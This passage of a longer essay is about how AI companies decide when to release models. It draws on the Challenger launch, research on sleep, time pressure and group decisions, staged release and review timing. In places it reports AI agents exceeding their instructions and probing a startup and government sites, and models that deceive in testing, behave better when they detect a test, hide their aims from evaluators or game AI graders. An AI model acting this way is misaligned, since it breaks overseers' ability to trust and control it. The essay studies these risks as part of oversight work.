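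Thirty-four engineers and managers at three sites joined a telephone conference on the evening of the 27th. Thiokol's engineers had spent the afternoon preparing charts. Their vice president, Robert Lund, presented their recommendation that NASA not launch with the seals colder than 53°F, the temperature on the coldest flight so far. Gas had leaked past the seals on that flight, leaving more soot than on any other.

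NASA's managers challenged the evidence. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. George Hardy, another NASA manager, was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. NASA officials later said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

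Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, explained the danger again with a sketch and photographs. They stopped when they saw that they were persuading nobody. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, asked Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers, including Lund, then decided in favour of launching, without asking the engineers to vote.

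When the call resumed, Thiokol's managers said the cold was a concern but the evidence was inconclusive, and they recommended launching. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign it, so a manager in Utah did. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's most senior launch officials did not know about Thiokol's written recommendation against launching or its engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

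Both Lund and Boisjoly told the commission that the burden of proof had shifted that night. A contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly, but this time the engineers had to show that it would fail. They could not do that with a few hours' work and a handful of damaged seals. The side that has to prove its case usually loses when there is little evidence, and a short review leaves little time to gather it.

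A little more time might well have changed the argument. The engineers and managers compared only the flights on which the seals had been damaged, and these had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The commission later put all 24 earlier flights on one chart. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, so that figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but anyone in the conference could have drawn the chart with another day and the flight records.

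### Was it the deadline or the habit?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years investigating the decision and disagreed with the commission. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct", and rejected the idea that ruthless managers had broken rules to launch on time.

On this account, the decisive events took place over several years. Engineers had found damaged seals on earlier flights and tried various repairs, including a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because nothing terrible has happened yet. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005),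 a summary for people who work on patient safety, adds that knowledge had become confined to separate parts of the organisation.

If Vaughan is right, postponing the launch by a day would have helped less than the chart suggests, because the same managers would have looked at the chart still believing that damaged seals were normal. Someone needed to object when the first damaged seal came back, while the programme could still redesign the joint without calling off a launch.

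The two explanations are compatible, though. The managers found the warning unconvincing because they had accepted damage for years, and the schedule left them only one evening to judge it. An AI company can have both problems. If five models in a row have each shown a little more deception in testing than the last and caused no disaster, the team working on the sixth will see its own result as ordinary and will be especially hard to persuade otherwise in the last two days before release.

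### What hurry and lost sleep do to judgement

According to an appendix to the commission's report, some managers on the call had slept less than two hours the night before. Researchers have studied lost sleep and time pressure for decades, mostly in laboratories.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles about people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Lapses of attention increased by 0.78 standard deviations, so a typical sleepless person had more of them than about 78% of rested people. Reasoning accuracy fell by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. *The Neurocognitive Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Lowe, Safati and Hall, 2017) pooled 61 studies of people who had slept, but too little. Their performance across all the tests was 0.38 standard deviations worse,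 enough to move an average person down to about the 35th percentile.

These results suggest that a tired reviewer can still follow an argument but may miss the line on page 30 that contradicts it, which is a serious weakness in someone who reads test reports.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Moore and Tenney (2012) reviewed it in *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, without calculating an average effect. They concluded that hurried people consider fewer options, rely on familiar methods and do worse work, but that each extra hour improves the work less than the one before.

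In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?*, ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) had about forty hospital doctors diagnose written cases. Those under time pressure made 37% more errors. In *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking*, Kirchler and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,700 people either to choose between gambles within seven seconds or to wait before choosing. The hurried group took more risks to avoid a loss. People who see a delayed launch as a loss may also take more risks when hurried, although a launch week is a very different kind of hurry from a seven-second limit.

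None of these studies looked at AI release meetings. Most participants worked alone on short tasks with a known right answer, whereas a release group works together over days, with a great deal of money at stake. The research gives good reason to expect hurried and tired reviewers to miss more, but we can't use it to predict how many bad releases an extra week would prevent.

### What a week is worth

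A company can still work out how much an extra week of review would have to reduce the risk to justify the delay. Suppose a week's delay costs $50 million and the feared harm would cost $20 billion. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.0025, so the week is worth it if it cuts the probability of harm by more than 0.25 percentage points.

Whether a delay reduces the risk enough to justify its cost depends on what the testers would do with the time. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a dangerous fault, and a 30% chance that releasing it with the fault would cause $20 billion of harm. The risk of that harm is then 0.6%. If another week of testing has a 50% chance of finding the fault, and the company fixes whatever it finds, the risk falls to 0.3%. That reduction is worth $60 million, which is more than the week costs. A second week with the same chance of finding a remaining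 fault is worth only $30 million, which is less than it costs, so the company should launch after one week.

Nobody can estimate such probabilities to a fraction of a percentage point, so the calculation is more useful in reverse, as a question for anyone who wants a longer or shorter review. A tester who wants another week should be able to name the test they would run and the result that would change the decision. If there is no such test, the extra week achieves nothing, however large the feared harm.

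The company bears the whole cost of the delay, but if it expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it would delay the release only if the review cut the chance of harm by more than 2.5 percentage points. So even a company that judges its own interests well will choose reviews that are too short for everyone else. The $50 million estimate for the delay may be too high, since many sales would be postponed rather than lost, but it leaves out the benefits people would have gotten from the model that week.

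### Protecting the time

The simplest protection is a minimum review period, such as the ten working days suggested earlier for the company launching a coding model. The period should begin when reviewers have the final results for the version that customers will get. Otherwise a company can start the period with an early checkpoint and change the model before the review ends. If the company does change the model during the review, it should repeat the tests that the change could affect and give reviewers time to read the new results.

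A fixed minimum will sometimes be longer than necessary. The reviewers may finish on the third day, and a correction to a hosted chatbot's spelling doesn't need two weeks. The company can set shorter periods for minor updates, provided that someone other than the product team decides what counts as minor. It should also decide beforehand what happens if the period ends with an important test unfinished. Unless the rule is that the release waits, the reviewers will have to prove that something is wrong, as Thiokol's engineers had to.

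A company can also wait to announce a date until the decision owner has approved the release. Staff still need an internal target so they can order chips and train support workers, but they can move it without embarrassment. Once customers, partners and journalists know the date, the company has to explain any delay publicly. When a company can't avoid a date, as with an annual conference, it can copy the GPT-4o fallback and have something already approved to show.

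A company can still delay a release after announcing it publicly. In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed its promised open-weight model, which it had already postponed once, to run more safety checks. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* quotes Altman explaining that the company could not take the model back once it was out. The delay was embarrassing but short, and OpenAI published the weights that August.

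### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets a company keep learning after the review ends. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for GPT-2, an early text generator that it feared people would misuse. It published the weights of the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. The company and outside researchers could look for problems in each version before OpenAI released the next one.

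The term has since become vaguer. According to *Staged release*, a post on an AI safety forum, a company with a hosted model might start with fewer users, a weaker version, or no access to features such as further training. The post questions how much this achieves, because most new models are only slightly more capable than the last, and a company that tests thoroughly, leaves a safety margin and monitors use shouldn't need stages. But it also says that no company seemed to be doing all of that very well, and that stages will probably matter more as models come closer to enabling catastrophic misuse.

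A small first stage of release can miss rare faults. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a model, a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. A fault that appears once in a million has a 1% chance. The company would need about three million conversations for that rarer fault to have a 95% chance of appearing, and somebody would still have to recognise it.

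The company should decide beforehand what it hopes to learn at each stage of the release and who can stop the next stage. If access widens automatically every Monday, the stages only delay the full launch.

### Emergencies

Some decisions can't wait ten days. A company may need to switch off a model that is attacking somebody's computers, or release a corrected version of a dangerous model that is already on sale. A written emergency procedure should state who can declare an emergency, which steps they may skip, and how soon the decision lapses unless the usual group confirms it. A rival's launch should not count as an emergency, or the company will end up using the emergency procedure for every launch.

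Stopping an activity should require less evidence than releasing a model. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alarm within 30 minutes is a good example, because a false alarm wastes a few hours of computing and a missed one may do far more harm. OpenAI has also built a control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

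Recognising the emergency took much longer in the summer of 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised activity by its agents in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Those signals are clearer in hindsight than they were among the other odd things that agents do in testing. Even so, the two-month delay suggests that short reviews are risky, because a ten-day review that began in May might have ended with all the reviewers satisfied.

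In the training pauses that followed, OpenAI fixed the requirement and let the date move, unlike in a launch schedule. During the first pause, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI paused training again in September, after more agents had exceeded their instructions, this time on US government websites. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). This pause lasted 11 days. Because OpenAI itself judged when it was confident enough, outsiders can't tell whether the work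 took 11 days or the company was unwilling to wait longer.

### Publishing two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two figures for every new generation of model. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it specified in advance. The review would cover what the model can now do, what nobody should trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

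They are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases the next model before it has dealt with important doubts about the last one. They don't claim that checking must take less time than building, or that a particular ratio of the two is safe, since a short review can be better than a long one.

Reviews can quickly fall behind when a company builds models faster than it can review them. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and its one review team needs 90 days for each. By day 360, the company has built six models. The team has reviewed three and is working on the fourth, which has been ready since day 240. Nobody has started reviewing the other two, and the company may already be using them to build the seventh. Even though every review was thorough, the findings now arrive too late to affect much.

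Each company would therefore also publish a rule stating what it must do before it takes the next major step, such as complete certain tests or formally accept a known doubt. The figures would show when the company was falling behind, and it would have to stop if it hadn't done what the rule required.

A company could manipulate both figures. It could start the building clock late, or shorten the review by leaving out the difficult parts. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to keep the clocks and raw records. Until one exists, they want companies to publish their definitions alongside the figures. Investors might also treat a short checking time as an achievement. But the figures would take little effort to produce, and the dispute about o3 would have been much easier to judge if OpenAI had published them for each model since GPT-4.

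### When only the public has to wait

A longer review before public release gives the company more time to use the model while the public waits. The calculation about a week's delay left out this drawback.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, tentatively recommends that companies not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Its main concern is AI that takes over AI research. A company could use such a model to build a more capable successor, and hidden faults in the first model could shape the successor's goals. A public safety review of the successor could come too late, because by then the successor might be able to pass the tests while hiding its aims, or the company might depend on it too much to stop.

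Delay also leaves outsiders further behind. Governments and researchers can't respond to abilities they haven't seen, while a few people inside one company can use a much stronger model than anyone else has. The post's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public after four months of internal use. The post tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, and that sharing it with selected partners, as Anthropic did, provides only a small part of the benefit of a public release.

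The post also gives reasons for delaying release. Holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, because criminals can't access it. Public release lets rivals learn from the model and speed up their own research, which the post describes as plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing it. Delay might also make it easier to argue for slower development later.

The case of Mythos is less clear than the post suggests. Each month of restricted access gave the partners time to repair some of the software flaws the model could exploit. According to the post, the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But the risk of a wave of serious cyberattacks could justify a few months' wait, even if the attacks would fall well short of a global catastrophe.

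The risk of using a model internally before release depends on why the company is holding it back. If the company is worried that criminals would misuse the model, keeping it in-house removes most of the danger, and the main drawback is the one the post describes. If the company is worried about the model's own behaviour, as it was with GPT-6.1 Astra, internal use may be riskier than release, because the model can affect its successors. A company that thinks such a model needs another month of testing before customers can have it should also keep it out of its own research for that month.

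## Running the decision meeting

A longer review gives people time to find a model's flaws, but someone still has to put the findings together, and at most companies that probably happens in a meeting. Psychologists have often seen groups of sensible people choose something that few of them would have chosen if they had known all the facts, and have tested several remedies. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies in an AI release meeting. The evidence comes from laboratories, hospitals and firms, so companies can use it to judge which remedies may be worth adopting, but not to estimate how many bad releases they would prevent.

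### When each person holds one piece

Suppose five people are deciding whether to release a model that handles companies' accounts. All five know that it beat the last model on the standard tests, that its filters work and that customers are waiting. Each also knows something the others don't. The head of safety has noticed that the model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. The head of product knows that the first big customer will let the model make payments, and the head of security knows that this customer deletes its logs after a day. The head of research remembers that the last round of training rewarded speed. The lawyer knows that the contract requires 30 days' notice before the company can withdraw the model.

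None of these facts alone would stop a launch, but together they mean that a model that may misbehave when unwatched will have access to money, with few records and no quick way to switch it off. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem in which the best choice becomes clear only if group members pool facts that each of them alone knows.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes the classic experiment, a mock student election. Students read about three invented candidates and then met in groups of four to choose one. All three candidates had four bad points, but Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to four each for B and C. In 18 groups, every member read all the information about the candidates, and 83% of these groups chose A.

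In the other 38 groups, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of its bad ones. In 21 of those groups, each member also read all of B's good points and only one of B's bad points. The four members still had the complete file between them, and the instructions had warned them that colleagues might know things they didn't. Of the 38 groups, 18% chose A.

Discussion seems to have made matters worse. In the 21 groups whose information favoured B, 61% of members preferred B beforehand and 75% did afterwards. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, although most had already read these points.

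Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances of coming up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a group of four has a 76% chance of hearing a fact that all of them know and a 30% chance of hearing a fact that only one of them knows. Across the whole experiment, 25 groups started with three members against one, and the lone member's candidate never won.

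*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of those only one member knew, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone knew everything. Meeting in person or communicating by computer made no difference, so a group deciding on a release probably loses little by meeting on a call.

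Discussing facts that everyone already knows does not seem to improve a group's decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had won a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how many facts they discussed that not every member knew beforehand. A release group could therefore spend an hour on test scores that everyone has read without making a better decision.

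The experimenters in these studies arranged the facts to mislead, whereas real facts often all point the same way. The textbook chapter *Group Decision Making*, from Lumen Learning, also cautions that laboratory groups usually get more information than people have in real life. Nobody knows how many release decisions are hidden profiles, but the way AI companies divide work could easily produce them, because the testers, sales staff and security engineers each see a different part of the problem.

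### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis studied groups under much more pressure than the students in the election experiment, who had no boss and no launch date. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group can come to care more about agreeing than about making a good decision. One of his main cases was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy approved in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who had opposed the plan in writing, later regretted saying so little in the meetings.

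Janis's symptoms of groupthink include a feeling that the group can't fail, pressure on doubters, members keeping their worries to themselves and a habit of treating silence as consent. On the Tuesday call about the coding model, the chief executive asked for reasons to stop and nobody spoke, which would fit the last two symptoms. Janis thought groupthink was most likely in a close-knit group that was under stress, cut off from outsiders and led by someone who made their preference clear.

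Janis's theory of groupthink became famous but has not done very well in tests. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, which makes it easy to find faults in the failures. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) found little support for the theory as a whole. *Alive and Well After 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) was more favorable, but still found little evidence that closeness within a group causes bad decisions. The evidence was better for Janis's claims about overbearing leaders and poor procedures.

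Closeness among members may even help. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everybody had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when the important clues were split among the members. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled what they knew. So there seems to be little reason to break up a release group because its members get on well, and the behaviour of its leader matters more.

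### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose five people must judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three (about 31%), four (36%) or five (17%) of them are right.

Now suppose that in half of meetings everyone follows the first speaker, who is right 70% of the time. The group's accuracy falls from 84% to 77%, halfway to the first speaker's 70%. Adding four more people who behave the same way raises it only to about 80%.

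Following the first speaker does the most damage when everyone agrees. If five independent people give the same answer, that answer is right almost 99% of the time. In the group that follows the first speaker half the time, a unanimous answer is right only 74% of the time. All five are wrong together about 15% of the time, compared with 0.2% when they judge separately. A chief executive who hears five people agree can't tell whether they judged independently.

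A majority vote of independent judgements improves accuracy only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and in a hidden profile they usually aren't. In the 21 groups whose facts favoured B, only 25% of members preferred the best candidate before the discussion. If five people each had a 25% chance of being right about a release and voted without discussion, the majority would be right only about 10% of the time, less often than any one of them. A meeting therefore has to collect people's separate judgements and also bring out the facts that only one person knows.

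### Writing first, and hiding the verdicts for a while

The simplest way to keep judgements separate is to have people write them down before anyone speaks. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), students answered the same factual questions several times. When they saw other people's answers, their own became more similar, but the group did not become more accurate.

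Discussion can still help after people have written down their own answers. In *Aggregated Knowledge From a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) had more than 5,000 people answer general-knowledge questions alone and then discuss some of them in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the Delphi method, in which experts give written estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Delphi beat ordinary discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. These results are encouraging, but general-knowledge questions have answers that can be looked up, unlike the question of whether to release a powerful AI.

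The study closest to an AI company's work gives only weak evidence that discussion helps. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The study measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of colleagues outside their discussion pair. Over all judgements, agreement fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%. Among judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, it rose from 59% to 68%, but on so few comparisons that chance could explain the difference. The apparent rise from 53% to 68% compares all judgements before discussion with only the confident ones afterwards. Agreement also doesn't show that the researchers were right. Still, after discussion, confident judgements matched colleagues' preferences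 more often than judgements overall (68% versus 49%), so it is probably worth asking people to write down how sure they are.

Opening the meeting by reading out the written verdicts may be a mistake. *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that followed and solved fewer hidden profiles. A chair can avoid this by withholding the verdicts until everyone has presented their facts.

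The chair can also ask for facts that only one person has. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave members of a group extra clues about different suspects in a murder mystery. When they told the whole group who knew most about which suspect, members brought up more of their private clues. Job titles in a release group are a poor guide to who has read the latest logs.

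### Letting the leader speak last

When a leader speaks first, everyone else has a position to follow. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, Flowers (1977) trained some leaders to state their own solution at once and stress agreement, and others to hold back and encourage discussion. The groups with restrained leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were close to one another made no difference.

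*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) found that leaders who had been thinking about their own power talked more, and that their teams communicated less openly and did worse. The effect disappeared when the researchers reminded leaders that everyone in the team could contribute.

Both experiments changed several things about the leader at once, so they don't show how much the order of speaking matters by itself. The case for having the leader speak last rests partly on common sense, but doing so takes no extra time. It works only if the leader also avoids showing a preference before then. A chief executive who sighs at every objection reveals one without speaking. If everyone already knows what the leader wants, written verdicts will help more, especially if a chair who isn't the leader collects them.

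The one good reason for a leader to speak early is to share a fact that nobody else has. If the chief executive knows that a customer plans to connect the model to a power station, the group needs to hear this at the start. The leader can share such facts when everyone else shares theirs, and hold back only the verdict on whether to release.

### One question at a time

People who like a product tend to judge everything about it favorably, which psychologists call the halo effect. If the new model writes beautifully, for example, its test results may look better than they are. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes a remedy for company boards. The group lists the questions that matter before it sees the evidence, answers each one without considering the others, and discusses the overall decision only after answering them all.

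The idea goes back to the 1950s, when Daniel Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression, which predicted very little. Kahneman made them score six traits one at a time, and these scores predicted soldiers' performance much better. To his surprise, the interviewers' overall impression was also useful when they formed it after scoring the traits.

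Later research on job interviews supports this. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated that scores from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. But structured interviews also ask every candidate the same questions, so separate scoring explains only part of the difference. An employer also interviews many people for similar jobs and can see how those it hires perform, while an AI company makes few major releases. No controlled trial of the full procedure on company decisions seems to exist.

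For a release, the group might separately score how much the model helps a criminal, how often it exceeds its permissions, how good the tests were and how quickly the company could withdraw it. The group shouldn't average the scores. A model that scores 9 out of 10 on four questions and 1 on a fifth averages 7.4, but the low score may mean that it can help someone make a weapon. The group should use the criteria the company set beforehand to decide which low scores stop a release regardless of the other scores.

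*The Case for Behavioral Strategy* (Lovallo and Sibony, 2010) asked managers about 1,048 major business decisions and found that the quality of the process explained financial results about six times as well as the quality of the analysis. This finding isn't reliable, because the managers described the process after they knew the results, and people remember successful decisions as careful ones. Lumen Learning calls this outcome bias, and it affects nearly every study that asks participants to look back.

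### Imagining that the release has failed

In a pre-mortem, the group imagines that some months have passed and the plan has failed badly. Everyone then writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), partly because it can let people point out a plan's flaws and seem clever rather than disloyal.

Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The source, *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), did not measure whether anyone's reasons were correct. It compared explanations of events that people treated as certain with explanations of uncertain events. People who treated the outcome as certain gave longer explanations with more specific incidents. Whether they placed the event in the past or the future made little difference. The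 useful instruction to a group is therefore "it has failed", and giving the failure an imaginary date adds little.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the whole method in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. Students read a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. Some did a pre-mortem, while others criticised the plan in more ordinary ways, such as listing pros and cons. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. The experiment did not establish whether the students had been too confident, or whether their revised plans would have worked better.

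The evidence shows that a pre-mortem gives people more to say and makes them less sure. This is probably good for a group that has spent six months building a model and wants to release it. It could be bad for a group that is already too cautious, because it is easy to imagine a disaster for any product. A fair version would also ask the group to imagine that it held the model back and regretted it. In both versions, somebody then has to identify which of the listed reasons the company could check before launch.

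### A real objector or an appointed one

Janis recommended assigning someone to argue against the plan, and experiments give moderate support to using such a devil's advocate. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. It adds that the benefit may shrink when the facts are more misleading, as they are in the most difficult hidden profiles.

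In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tried a related procedure in which members argued for different options. These groups discussed more facts, both shared and unshared, than groups in ordinary discussion, but their decisions did not get significantly better with practice. It seems that a group can hear a fact without giving it enough weight. Similarly, the model of good group decisions in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) requires a thorough and unbiased discussion of the facts, followed by equally thorough and unbiased thinking about them by each member.

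The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks that pretended disagreement lacks most of the value of real disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a person who really disagreed with three kinds of devil's advocate. The real dissenter prompted the others to think of more and better solutions. In a companion study, people who faced a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the view they already held. They may have treated the exercise as a game they could win. Real objectors are also harder to dismiss, because everyone knows they will still object after the meeting.

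Nemeth's experiments measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether they made correct decisions. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) found that disagreement can also improve decisions. In the study, 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates. Groups whose members all started out preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that started with a real disagreement chose the best one more often, even when every member's initial preference was wrong. Stasser and Titus had looked for the same benefit and not found it, so it isn't guaranteed.

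A company can't order people to disagree sincerely, but it can find those who already do, often from their written verdicts. A lone dissenter in the student election never won, so if one of five people wants to hold the model back, the chair can give that person ten minutes to make the case and ask another member to check the evidence for it. If nobody objects, the group can invite the tester who was most worried or, failing that, appoint a devil's advocate. A real objector takes a risk that an appointed one doesn't, and will need some protection after the meeting.

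### What surgeons learned about checklists

Checklists are popular with people who want to improve decisions, largely because of one hospital study. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced a 19-item checklist. The surgical team had to confirm the patient's identity, introduce themselves by name and say what might go wrong. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications from 11% to 7%.

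The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to report whether they used such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but either change could easily have been due to chance.

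Several things could explain the difference. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and staff knew that researchers were watching. Nobody chose at random which operations would use the checklist, so other improvements may have happened at the same time. Ontario's hospitals were also safer to begin with, which left less room for improvement. But the most important explanation for an AI company is that Ontario's hospitals may have filled in the form without changing what they did. Nearly all of them reported using it nearly all the time, which seems too consistent for a new habit among thousands of busy surgeons.

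A trial in Norway suggests that checklists can work when staff take them seriously. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced a checklist to surgical departments in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*).

A checklist helps people remember steps that everyone agrees are necessary. For a release, these might include checking that the testers used the version customers will get, that every important test has finished, and that someone has tried switching the model off. The group still has to judge whether 11 failures are too many. A product manager who ticks twelve boxes alone the night before the meeting will probably get Ontario's results. It is better for the chair to read each item aloud and for the person who did the work to answer.

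### Could an AI model be the critic?

A model can read every test log and all five people's notes in a few minutes, so it might notice that five facts, each tolerable alone, are intolerable together. Companies will also be tempted to ask it whether they should release the next model.

Baig and colleagues used the researchers' scores in TASTE to test this sort of judgement in AI models. They selected 92 pairs of safety research proposals for which a researcher had a clear, confident preference, and asked the models to predict it. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Most of the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points.

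Being good at other tasks did not seem to help. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that neatly answered the question at the top of the page, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy on the 18 affected pairs by 17 points. A launch team that asks "is this model ready for our October release?" may be encouraging the same mistake.

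The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because only the researchers had discussed their scores with a partner. The researchers were also fallible. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and before discussion their preferences matched their colleagues' only slightly more often than chance. Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from finding faults in a release.

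Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts fixed research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the original test, matched the best expert attempt's score with less than half the computing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, but the blogger thezvi cautions in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the test may measure experimental design more than taste, and that the score might involve some leakage.

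*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. METR asked models to invent new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

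A release group should give an AI critic narrow questions with answers that a person can check. For example, the group could ask which results in the logs contradict the summary, or what experiment would distinguish a careful model from one that has recognised it is being tested. Spending half an hour checking ten of the critic's points is worthwhile even if nine are wrong and only one identifies a real fault. The critic should not have a vote, and the group should not count answers from five copies of one model as five separate opinions.

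The group would also be unwise to rely on the model under review, or a close relative of it, to criticise the model's release, because the relative may miss the same problems. Thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which is a reason for people to read the important evidence themselves.

### An agenda for 90 minutes

The agenda below is for five people, one of whom is the decision owner. Someone else chairs, preferably a person with no stake in the launch date. Two days before the meeting, everyone receives the same file of results. Each person sends the chair a written verdict, their confidence in it, and any important fact that the others may not know. Nobody else sees these beforehand.

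| Minutes | What the group does | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The chair reads out the decision, the criteria and what happens if the group remains unsure. | People change the standard to suit the results. |
| 5–25 | Each person, including the decision owner, has four minutes to report facts that others may not know. Nobody gives a verdict. | The group discusses only what everyone already knows. |
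| 25–45 | Everyone privately scores each main question. The chair shows all the scores at once, and the group discusses the largest disagreements. | A good overall impression hides one serious weakness. |
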